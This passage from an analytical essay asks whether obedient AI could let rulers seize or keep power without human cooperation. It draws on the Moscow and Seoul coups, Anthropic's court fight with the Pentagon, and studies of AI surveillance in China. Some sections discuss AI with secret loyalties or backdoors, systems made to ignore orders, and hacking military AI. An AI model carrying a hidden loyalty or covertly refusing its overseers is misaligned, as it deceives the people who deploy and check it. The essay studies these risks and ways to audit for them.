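Mowshowitz's reassurance can't be combined with Narayanan and Kapoor's, because the two depend on incompatible timelines. Mowshowitz thinks sincere disagreements about AI are usually about what future systems will be able to do, but Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing and differ from him mainly on how quickly capability turns into power. If this takes decades, as they expect, obedient AI will be around too long for its dangers to be dismissed as brief. If it takes only a few years, institutions will have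 little time to build the resilience on which Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends.

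## Would rulers still need other people's cooperation?

Nobody can rule with AI alone while orders still pass through people who might refuse them, whether advanced AI takes three years or thirty to change the world. Hadshar and Davidson expect AI to take over those people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep AI under human control, though they leave armies out of their analysis. Much of the disagreement is about how many people a ruler needs and how many of them AI could replace.

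### The power to refuse

In the sixteenth century the French writer Étienne de La Boétie observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands of his own, and that the people he rules lend him all the others. The American political scientist Gene Sharp developed this thought into a theory in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973). Soldiers and police provide a ruler's force, officials keep records and collect taxes, and taxpayers supply the money. If enough of them stop, the ruler can still give orders, but too few people will carry them out.

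Some refusals to cooperate work faster than others. Soldiers who won't clear a square can end a coup overnight, while a tax strike may take months to hurt a ruler. Even without AI, rulers don't need everyone's cooperation. The ruling family of Equatorial Guinea still needs guards, but it doesn't depend on taxpayers because it has oil revenue.

The more people a plan needs, the more likely it is that someone will refuse. Suppose a plan needs 200 people, and each independently has a 2% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98²⁰⁰, or 1.8%. If AI takes over 190 of the jobs, leaving 10 people, that chance rises to 0.98¹⁰, or 82%.

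Real helpers don't decide independently, because they hear the same news and watch one another. Suppose that in nine cases out of ten the plan looks lawful and nobody refuses, while in the tenth it looks criminal or doomed and each person has a 20% chance of refusing. The average refusal rate is still 2%, but the results are very different.

| Outcome | Helpers decide independently | Helpers react to the same events |
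|---|---|---|
| Nobody refuses, 200 helpers | 1.8% | 90% |
| Nobody refuses, 10 helpers | 82% | 91% |
| Ten or more refuse, 200 helpers | 0.7% | 10% |

Shared reactions can help or hinder the plotters, depending on how many refusals it takes to stop them. One official who leaks the plan to a newspaper may be enough, and then the public is much safer if people make up their minds separately. But if the plotters can replace anyone who refuses, only a mass refusal will stop them, and that is more likely when everyone reacts to the same events. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead China's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and the army attacked the protesters in June.

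Automation also matters less in this example when helpers react alike, since cutting their number from 200 to 10 raises the chance that everyone obeys only from 90% to 91%. A ruler can get a similar effect to automation by choosing loyal people. If each of 200 hand-picked helpers independently has a 0.1% chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is 82%, the same as with ten ordinary helpers. AI therefore helps a ruler most when a plan needs more people, or more skilled people, than the ruler can find among loyalists.

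Copies of an AI model would react even more alike than people do. If one model does 190 of the 200 jobs, its copies will nearly always respond to the same order in the same way, so they provide about one chance of refusal instead of 190. Even if the model were as likely to refuse as a person, the chance that neither it nor any of the ten remaining people would refuse is 0.98¹¹, or about 80%.

### Moscow in 1991 and Seoul in 2024

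On 19 August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders, including the KGB chairman and the ministers of defence and the interior, announced that they had taken power. The KGB was holding President Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea, and tanks drove into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, held out in the republic's parliament building while tens of thousands of people gathered outside. The plotters prepared to attack the building on the night of 20 August. But officers of Alpha, the KGB unit meant to lead the assault, didn't want to attack, and the commanders of the air force and the paratroopers were stalling or siding with Yeltsin. Participants disagree about whether anyone gave a final order. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and the next day the defence minister withdrew the troops.

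Obedient machines could have stormed the building without Alpha, but someone would still have had to give the order, and the plotters were hesitant from the start. On the first morning Alpha had men near Yeltsin's country house, but no order to arrest him came, so he was able to drive to Moscow. Machines waiting for the same order would have let him go too. Automation would have improved the plotters' chances, since they might have been bolder if they had been sure of their forces. It isn't clear that they would have won.

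In South Korea, the president was more determined than the people under him. Late on 3 December 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and a military decree banned all political activity, including that of the National Assembly. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Soldiers and police went to the Assembly building, and some soldiers broke in through the windows. But 190 members also got in, some by climbing the fence. At about one in the morning they voted unanimously to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

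The head of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the Assembly, which Yoon denied. A colonel testified that he had told reinforcements to wait instead of going there. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and partly to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

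Automation would probably have mattered more in Seoul than in Moscow. The vote to lift martial law needed 151 members and 190 took part, so machines could have prevented it by keeping out 40 of them within about two and a half hours. Yoon would still have had to govern the next day with civil servants, judges and workers who could refuse in slower ways, but he would have had time to arrest the people most likely to organise those refusals.

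These two failed coups show that soldiers' reluctance can matter a great deal. But refusal is easiest to notice when it succeeds, so the two cases don't show how often reluctance matters.

### What AI has taken over so far

No army is known to be able to seize a capital without soldiers. In the war in Ukraine, software can steer some drones through the last part of an attack, but people launch and repair them. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how the language model Claude could be set up to identify a target, decide that it meets the criteria for attack, and launch a strike. Claude's maker, Anthropic, told the government that the model couldn't yet do this reliably.

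Even a mostly automated force would need technicians, though fewer than the number of soldiers today, and they would work further from the violence. They might also be less likely to refuse orders, because charging a drone's battery may be easier for a technician than shooting at neighbours is for a soldier.

In policing, AI has taken over more of the work of finding people than of arresting them, and officers still have to make arrests in person.

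Office work is easier to automate, because a government can use it to do serious harm without force. In Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak recalls his earlier warning about a "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", AI tax inspectors who would never leak, report wrongdoing or resign when told to go after the government's opponents. A tax office can open an audit or withhold a refund with a few keystrokes, and it needs police only if someone refuses to pay.

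The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) contains some evidence of how much the American government relied on one AI model. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The government's personnel office blocked Claude that day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week, while the military allowed itself six months. Because the first two agencies stopped using Claude so quickly, they had probably not given it much work that their staff could no longer do. They may have switched to a competitor's model, though, so this is only a rough test.

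By late 2026, AI could help a ruler find opponents and harass them through paperwork, but a ruler who wanted to arrest them, or hold a capital against a crowd, still needed people to do it. The number of staff is also a poor measure of how much protection they give. An office may keep a hundred people to approve the software's recommendations, but they protect little unless some of them are able and willing to stop an order.

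### A supplier that refused

Once software does a person's job, the power to refuse passes from that person to whoever trains and controls the software. Anthropic used that power in a dispute with the US Department of Defense.

The department had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms of use had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law hadn't been written for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons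 on its own.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable but said the department had many other suppliers, who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a "supply chain risk", excluding it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, after Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning, the official negotiating with Amodei emailed him to say they were "very close" to a deal.

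Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising official policy, and that the company didn't fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by "an adversary". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law covers manipulation by "any person", and the majority held that it doesn't require a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but based their decision on its conduct.

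The two courts also stressed different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic couldn't see how the department used Claude, and couldn't change or shut down a model after delivering it. The company therefore had no technical means to enforce the two prohibitions in its contract. The D.C. Circuit looked at Anthropic's control before delivery. Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks, which had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version, and Lin noted that Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. But the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would train its contractual limits into the model, so that a defence system might "fail to engage", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.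 The findings can both be true, since a company that can't interfere with a delivered model still decides how to train the next one.

The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it doesn't ban Claude from the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed this on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

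Anthropic's refusal had some effect. The department couldn't replace Claude immediately, and the government kept talking to Anthropic about a newer model. But OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of the break. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei told his staff was "safety theater". A government with several suppliers can replace one that refuses, much as the Chinese leadership replaced General Xu. Suppliers could seriously obstruct a government only if all the capable ones refused, and there are far fewer capable suppliers than soldiers.

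The department asked only for lawful uses, not for help with a coup, and many people would rather have an elected government than a private company decide how the army uses its tools. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, welcomed the ruling because it kept companies' opinions out of the chain of command. He had a point, because one supplier might use its control to refuse surveillance, but another could use the same control to paralyse a government. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that a chief executive with secretly loyal AI in a country's ministries might not have to seize anything, because making the systems ignore certain orders could be enough.

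In her dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned of the opposite danger, that contractors would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials similarly argue that no company can promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation.

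### Who else has the same AI

If open-weight and other public models stay only a few months behind the best, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, no ruler is likely to have a permanent monopoly on AI. But a coup can be over before those models catch up. The 1991 attempt in Moscow lasted three days, and martial law in Seoul in 2024 lasted about six hours.

A ministry can also get more power from the same model than a newspaper can, because it can afford to run far more copies. 80,000 Hours considers a more hopeful possibility, that progress will come to depend less on expensive training and more on the computing a model uses while it works. More companies could then build leading models, but running them on a large scale would still require many computers.

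Open-weight models help rulers as well as their opponents, because nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, and the government can retrain it to stop refusing requests. If open-weight models remain nearly as capable as the best models, a refusal like Anthropic's will delay a determined government by a few months at most.

Some developers have limited access to their strongest computer security tools, because a model that finds flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which offered its new model Mythos for defensive work. The company briefed senior officials before anyone outside it could use the model, and later gave government partners access. According to news reports cited in the California ruling, NASA and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, were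 among those starting to use it.

This is a sensible precaution against criminals, but it also gives a few companies and agencies an ability that people who might need to resist them lack. 80,000 Hours describes hacking as one route to a coup. Someone with a large enough lead in hacking could break into many of a country's military AI systems at once, then disable them or turn them against the government. Such a lead becomes more useful as the army relies more on AI.

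Barak is less worried about computer security than about concentrated power. He expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers, since even a small hospital could afford an AI that installs updates and watches its network all night. He accepts that attackers may adopt AI sooner, and supports some restrictions if they are narrow and address a specific, measurable risk. By that standard, a temporary limit on one dangerous ability is easier to justify than keeping a whole model from the public. The limit would also be safer if some of the first users were independent of the government and able to check the government's systems.

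### Whether safeguards could replace human refusal

If machines replace people who might have refused an unlawful order, engineers could try to make the machines refuse too. Anthropic trains Claude to follow a written constitution, which includes a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. This could protect against a coup better than a human army would, because all copies of a model respond alike and so would all refuse to take part. But someone who found a way around the refusal could use every copy.

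Barak thinks that relying on an AI's character in this way is "doomed to fail", and gives three reasons in Windows on Theory. He doesn't want AI to have the independence this would require. He thinks Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance were good for civil liberties, for example, but wouldn't want an AI to decide to leak secrets. An AI in a classified system also knows too little to recognise a coup, because it can't read the news or talk to a neighbour. And armed forces need systems that follow clear rules, so they will press suppliers for models that refuse less.

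The first reason applies more to leaking than to refusing. An AI that declines to fire on a parliament takes no action of its own, and people already expect soldiers to refuse such an order. The second reason is harder to answer, because plotters can divide a coup into harmless-looking tasks. In Seoul, an AI might have been told that a lawful president had declared an emergency and wanted the doors of a building closed. To know whether to refuse, it would have needed to know the constitution and which building was meant. Engineers could handle the most obvious cases with fixed rules, such as never keeping legislators out of their chamber, and these would suit Barak's preference for predictable systems.

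The dispute over Claude supports Barak's third reason. The government cut off Anthropic for keeping two restrictions, and an appeals court has treated refusals trained into a model as a possible supply chain risk. A rule against helping with coups might be easier to defend than those restrictions, because a government could hardly object to it in public. But under the court's reading, good motives don't protect a supplier. A legislature would probably have to require the rule to make it secure.

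Testing for hidden loyalties addresses a different danger, AI that secretly serves someone other than its user. 80,000 Hours considers such audits promising, along with tighter security inside AI companies to prevent undetected tampering. In the Claude case, the department and its cloud providers currently test every new model before operational use by comparing its answers with earlier results and with human ones. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. Michael still warned in his memo of a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, though the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If his warning was sincere, the department didn't trust its own tests to rule out a hidden loyalty in anyone's AI.

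Better audits would not stop a head of state who openly has the army's AI trained to obey him, because there would be nothing hidden to find. He could also cancel the audits. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people in authority may remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

Barak would rely more on oversight. He points out that American courts and Congress have been much slower than the executive to adapt to AI, and he wants them, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models too. He thinks AI could make a good inspector. People can erase its memory afterwards, so it could see more secret material than any human inspector, and nobody can hide wrongdoing from it by handing over too many documents to read.

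In August 2025, Anthropic and the General Services Administration, the executive agency that buys supplies for the government, agreed to provide Claude to all three branches of the American government. Six months later, after Trump's order, the agency suspended every Anthropic model on its AI platform. If Congress and the courts get their AI through the executive, the executive can take it away, so they would need their own contracts and computers.

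Equal access to AI also doesn't give a legislature any force. South Korea's National Assembly knew what was happening and had the legal power to end it, but it still depended on soldiers holding back. Better AI would have helped its members most if it had uncovered the planning beforehand. Equal access works best alongside rules that keep people in the few jobs where a refusal could stop a coup, such as guarding a parliament, even if machines could do those jobs more cheaply.

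### What evidence would settle the question

Cases where a government's own people refuse to cooperate would provide more useful evidence than counts of AI users or laboratory tests of models, neither of which will settle the question. If police went on strike or soldiers stayed in their barracks, and a government still kept control of its capital with machines for several weeks, that would largely confirm Hadshar's view. If governments automated heavily and refusals still stopped them, perhaps because technicians walked out, the older theory would have passed a serious test.

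Some evidence about whether rulers would still need other people's cooperation can be gathered in advance. An army could use an exercise to estimate how many people would have to cooperate for a small group to seize the capital, and repeat the count each year as it buys new systems. A fall from thousands to a few dozen would be a warning even if the total number of soldiers hadn't changed. Researchers could divide a coup into ordinary-looking tasks and measure how often AI models detect the plot. They could also plant hidden loyalties in test models and measure what share of them independent auditors find, including auditors whose own AI is a generation behind.

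## Does AI surveillance keep governments in power?

Many governments now buy AI to watch for crowds, which rulers have reason to fear even when their soldiers are obedient. Researchers have begun to measure the results, mostly in China. Their evidence bears on three claims that are easy to confuse: that AI surveillance reduces protest, that it makes regimes last longer, and that it can make a regime impossible to remove. Protests are common enough that the first claim can be studied with a few years of data. The other two are harder to test because regimes often last for decades, and no government has had this technology for much more than ten years.

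### Facial recognition and unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a government database of contracts. In about 28,000 of the contracts, police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies.

Police bought more AI and more cameras after unrest. When a prefecture, the level of government between a province and a county, had 18 more incidents of unrest than usual in one quarter, it signed roughly 0.7 more AI contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7. A year after buying AI, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

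It is harder to tell whether the AI worked. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make AI look like a cause of protest. The economists got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but which no police force controls. They first estimated how much unrest the weather would produce in each prefecture, given whether people were protesting elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether less of that unrest happened where police had already bought more AI. Their equation, leaving out the terms for each prefecture, quarter and local economy, was

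*U* = *a*·*AI* + *b*·*W* + *c*·(*W* × *AI*).

*U* is unrest, *W* is how favourable the weather is to unrest, and *AI* is the amount the police had already bought. All three are in standard deviations from the average, a measure of how widely prefectures and quarters differ. If *c* is negative, AI weakens the effect of the weather. The estimates were *a* = −0.008, *b* = 0.918 and *c* = −0.227, which give these predictions:

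| Police AI already bought | Unrest in average weather | Unrest when weather is one standard deviation more favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.92 |
| One standard deviation above average | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| Two standard deviations above average | −0.02 | 0.45 |

Beraja and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more AI cuts the effect of favourable weather on protest by a quarter. AI made almost no difference in average weather, so it seems to have dampened surges of unrest rather than cut protest overall by a quarter. The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error that allows for anything from almost no reduction in the weather's effect to a reduction of about half.

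AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect on unrest, so the result is less likely to merely reflect richer or better-run prefectures. Cameras alone had no clear effect either, but facial recognition worked better where police had also bought cameras.

The data come from news reports about a country that censors news, though the economists point out that censors generally allow reports of local unrest. The data count events regardless of crowd size, and a few prefectures account for much of the total. Unlike the weather, buying AI was a choice, and a police chief who bought it may have taken other steps against protesters at the same time. The economists ruled out extra police hiring as the explanation, but they couldn't observe everything a police force does. They also don't claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

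Research by the political scientist Xu Xu also suggests that surveillance deters people. According to an abstract in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), he drew on an experiment, a national survey and a comparison based on the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. He expects digital surveillance to spread quickly because people hardly notice it and so have little reason to resist.

### What officials do once they can find their opponents

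Surveillance may also change how a government treats people who never protest. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who can't tell radicals from moderates has to keep everyone fairly content, for instance with welfare payments and support for farmers. Once surveillance lets him find the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them and do less for everyone else.

Xu tested this by studying a police system called the Golden Shield Project in about 2,860 Chinese counties. The project's first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in hotels and stations, and to software that monitored websites. The second phase added street cameras. Because the government installed the system in stages, Xu could compare changes in counties that had it with changes over the same years in counties that didn't.

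After the first phase, spending on police, prosecutors and courts grew by between 3.6% and 11.6% more in counties with the system than elsewhere, depending on the statistical method. Welfare spending also grew, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than elsewhere. In the 660 counties that piloted the cameras, the number of known political prisoners rose by about 0.1 per county per year, compared with an average of 0.13. That is a large proportional increase, but it amounts to only about 63 people a year across all the pilot counties. The true figure is probably higher, since human rights groups don't learn of every arrest.

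By 2017 the difference in arrests between the pilot counties and other counties had disappeared. Xu suggests that officials may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens had learned to hide, but his data don't show which. The pilots were also meant to demonstrate the cameras to the rest of China, so other counties may have adopted them too.

Much of the early system consisted of databases and keyword searches rather than AI, and security budgets also pay for ordinary policing. Even so, the results give some support to Hadshar's fear that leaders who need their citizens less will do less for them. They don't show that the regime became more secure, because Xu measured what officials did and not whether their actions worked.

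### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The harshest known use of these methods is in Xinjiang, in north-west China, where about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. Police there use a phone app to communicate with the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines information from cameras, checkpoints and many other sources. The security company Cure53 reverse-engineered a copy of the app for Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (May 2019) to find out what instructions officials received through it.

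The app prompted officials to record a person's height, blood type, car, bank account, relatives, and religious and political status. The platform tracked the movements of phones, ID cards and vehicles, and monitored how much electricity each household used. It flagged people who used more electricity than normal, carried a phone registered to somebody else, or left their home area without permission, and sent officials to investigate them. Officials also had to investigate people who had stayed abroad "too long" and relatives of people who had changed their phone number. Avoiding the front door could also count against someone, as could using any of the 51 internet tools the app listed as suspicious, including WhatsApp.

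Much of this required little artificial intelligence. Many of the rules were simple conditions, such as flagging a driver for investigation if they weren't the car's registered owner. But Human Rights Watch couldn't log in or examine the central system, so it may have missed more sophisticated analysis.

The surveillance still took a lot of human work. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government agencies and state companies to visit households regularly, and some later had to stay in Muslims' homes. That is one visiting official for every 65 Turkic Muslims, nearly three times the Stasi's ratio of employees to citizens, though the comparison is rough because the visitors were not professional spies. The platform created more work for them by producing so many alerts, and one official lamented that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red.

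The app also scored officials on how well they carried out their tasks, and those who seemed disloyal risked detention themselves. The platform therefore helped the government control the officials it still needed, which may matter as much to a ruler as replacing them.

Most of the behaviour the platform flagged had no clear connection to terrorism, although Chinese officials claimed that the system targeted terrorists "with precision". By estimates that Human Rights Watch considers credible, the authorities held up to a million people in political education camps, or about one in 13 of Xinjiang's Turkic Muslims. The Xinjiang case doesn't show how much the software contributed to the government's control, because the authorities also used camps, checkpoints and home visits.

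### Language models as censors and police assistants

Language models could take over some of the reading and report-writing that wore out officials in Xinjiang. The evidence so far shows what Chinese agencies and companies are attempting, but it doesn't show how well it works.

In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were promoting a tool to search foreign social media for calls to protest against the Chinese government. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese security services, which OpenAI couldn't confirm. A month later the news site TechCrunch described a leaked Chinese dataset of 133,000 examples, meant to help a language model find politically sensitive text. The examples included complaints about rural poverty and about police who extorted money from businesspeople. A keyword filter would easily miss such complaints, because they can use only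 ordinary words.

*The Party's AI*, a December 2025 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes the use of AI in Chinese policing, courts and prisons, and official support for models in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. Those models could make the government rely less on human speakers, who might sympathise with the people they monitor.

A model can also censor by refusing to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 political questions to Chinese and American models. Two of the Chinese models, DeepSeek and Ernie Bot, refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's models refused fewer than 3%. This lends some support to Pan's worry about people relying on a few models for information, but it doesn't show that users of the Chinese models know less or protest less, since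 many may look elsewhere for an answer.

### The protests of November 2022

On 24 November 2022 a fire in a block of flats killed ten people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, China's most heavily policed region. Many Chinese people believed covid restrictions had stopped the victims from escaping. Crowds protested in Urumqi the next day, and then in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities. Many of the protesters in Urumqi appeared to be Han Chinese, whom the authorities had treated far less harshly than Uyghurs.

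Surveillance didn't prevent these protests, but it helped police afterwards. They used phone-location data to find people who had been nearby, and stopped passers-by to check their phones for foreign apps. The street protests faded within days. In early December the government abandoned most of its lockdown rules, so it is hard to know whether people stayed home out of fear or because they had got much of what they wanted.

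The protests are compatible with the results of Beraja and colleagues, who estimate that even police with far more AI than average prevented only about half of the unrest that favourable weather would have caused. A grievance shared by hundreds of millions of people is a much stronger cause of unrest than good weather. The protests fit less well with Xu's theory, because the government had one of the world's largest surveillance systems and could identify many of the protesters, yet it changed a policy that affected everyone.

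### What AI learns from frightened people

The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace think AI could weaken a dictator by misleading him. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), they note that subordinates tell a dictator what he wants to hear. AI trained on their reports will repeat their falsehoods, which will then look like objective findings. The dictator becomes more confident in a bad policy, and officials produce more data to show that it is succeeding. AI can also spread false beliefs among voters in democracies, but elections and a free press give democracies other ways to discover mistakes.

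Censorship distorts the data that AI learns from, even when nobody is lying to the leader. In a 2021 study, Yang and Roberts trained one language program on Baidu Baike, an encyclopedia subject to Chinese censorship, and another on the Chinese-language Wikipedia. The programs learned different associations with words such as "democracy" and "freedom", which affected whether they judged news headlines to be positive or negative. Yang later found that AI censors became less accurate as past repression increased, which suggests that the damage is worst where a government has frightened people most.

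These findings can be reconciled with those on facial recognition because the two kinds of AI depend on different data. Fear changes what people write and what they tell officials, but not the shape of their faces or the location of their phones. AI should therefore be better at finding a known opponent than at estimating how many people secretly want the government to fall, a weakness the Stasi also had in 1989.

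A government also has to choose between frightening people and learning what they think. Xu suggests that officials have a reason to hide surveillance and most arrests, so that citizens keep speaking openly. But surveillance that people don't notice can't deter them, so he expects officials to publicise a few cases as a warning. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that constant monitoring makes people follow everyday rules at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to it. If so, people who have stopped worrying about the cameras may give the government better data but obey it less.

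### Whether regimes last longer

A regime that faces fewer protests doesn't necessarily last longer. Dictators also lose power to their own generals and colleagues, and a large protest may still bring down a government that has prevented many small ones.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, looked for effects across countries. They collected data on 1,636 surveillance AI deals made between 2008 and 2021, mostly from company announcements. China made 250 of them and the United States 215. Compared with its exports of other advanced technology, China's surveillance AI was 22 percentage points more likely to go to autocracies and weak democracies than to mature democracies. American sales had no such bias.

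Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. These governments also bought more Chinese weapons in those years. Mature democracies didn't respond to unrest by buying surveillance AI from China.

The study's most direct evidence on whether governments survive comes from 44 autocracies and weak democracies. Of the 21 that imported the most Chinese AI during unrest, one became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the other 23. If the six transitions had been spread among the countries at random, a split at least this uneven in the same direction would have occurred about 11% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. AI may also not be the cause, because governments determined to stay in power may buy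 it while also rigging elections and arming their police. Beraja and colleagues accept this explanation for another of their findings, that elections became less fair in countries that bought Chinese AI during unrest. Countries that bought American AI during unrest showed a similar but less certain decline, which suggests that the buyer's intentions matter more than who the seller is.

*The Digital Dictators* (2020), by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, reported that 37 of the 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year collapsed between 2000 and 2017, and that the survivors had used more digital repression on average than those that fell. The measure of repression included internet shutdowns and website blocking as well as monitoring, so the result is little evidence about AI in particular. Rich and well-organised governments may also be better at both surviving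 and running such systems. *How Authoritarianism Transforms* proposes a framework for studying digital dictatorship. It lists work by Kendall-Taylor and Frantz among the research on regime duration and protest, and calls for more comparisons between countries.

AI might also strengthen regimes through the industry that supplies them. *AI-tocracy* found that Chinese companies that won police contracts after unrest released about ten more software products over the next two years, including commercial software. This was an increase of almost half, and the companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. A dictator who buys surveillance may therefore help to improve it and to produce some economic growth that keeps people content, although the number of new products doesn't show how good they were.

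Showing that AI can make a regime impossible to remove would take far more evidence. Suppose ten governments each used AI surveillance intensively for ten years and none of them fell. If each had a 3% chance of falling every year, the chance that all ten would survive is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. This record would be barely enough to rule out a 3% annual risk, and a regime with that risk has about a 50% chance of falling within 23 years. The real record is shorter, and the governments in it differ in many other ways.

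Surveillance also doesn't protect a ruler whose forces stop obeying. Bangladesh's government had spent years buying tools to monitor phones and the internet before protests drove Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina from office in August 2024. The army had become unwilling to suppress the crowds. Her government had much less AI than China's, but even with better facial recognition, it would still have needed soldiers to suppress the protests.

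### How far the law reaches

Human Rights Watch concluded that many, and perhaps all, of the practices it described in Xinjiang appear to break Chinese law. China had no independent courts to enforce that law. Legal limits can therefore do little against an established dictatorship, but they might stop a democracy from building the same surveillance system.

Even in a democracy, police can ignore legal limits on surveillance. In 2022 the New Orleans city council allowed police to use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. In May 2025 *The Washington Post* revealed that police had been receiving automatic alerts for two years from a private network of more than 200 cameras, which scanned passers-by for people on a watch list. The alerts contributed to dozens of arrests. The police chief had paused them in April, after the newspaper began asking questions.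 A journalist in Xinjiang couldn't have published such a story, but it still took two years for the public in New Orleans to learn that police were ignoring the rule.

The European Union's AI Act has the best-known restrictions. Since February 2025 it has banned police from using live facial recognition, and other ways of identifying people remotely by their bodies, in public places. There are three exceptions:

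- searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

A country has to pass its own law before its police can use any of these exceptions. Police then need permission from a court or an independent authority for each use, although in an emergency they can start first and ask within 24 hours. The Act also bans companies and governments from collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases.

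Police may search recorded footage for a suspect under looser rules, which start to apply later than the ban. But a government that wants to punish protesters can use such footage to identify them the day after a march. The Act also exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and governments often describe unrest as a threat to national security.

Hungary, an EU member, tested these limits in March 2025, when its parliament passed a law that let the authorities ban Pride marches and identify participants with facial recognition. Critics argued that this violated the AI Act, and much of the dispute was over whether the police's system counted as live. In June the police banned the march in Budapest, but more than 100,000 people took part, according to the organisers. The police later said they wouldn't penalise those who attended. The threat of facial recognition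 evidently didn't deter the crowd, perhaps because people doubted that the government would fine so many voters less than a year before an election.

To find one kidnapper in a crowd, cameras have to scan everyone who walks past, so a country that makes full use of the Act's exceptions will have the equipment for what Bostrom called "turnkey totalitarianism". The Act also doesn't stop European companies from exporting products they may not sell in the EU, though separate export rules cover some surveillance tools. In Beraja and colleagues' data, Germany was second only to China in sales of "smart city" systems, which often include public cameras.

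## Could the damage be permanent, and how likely is it?

The claim that obedient AI is an existential danger depends on the damage lasting at least a thousand years, and nobody can yet observe whether AI surveillance would keep a government in power that long. Bostrom told Read in 2023 that an existential catastrophe must have "some sort of indefinite longevity" as well as being bad.

### What permanence requires

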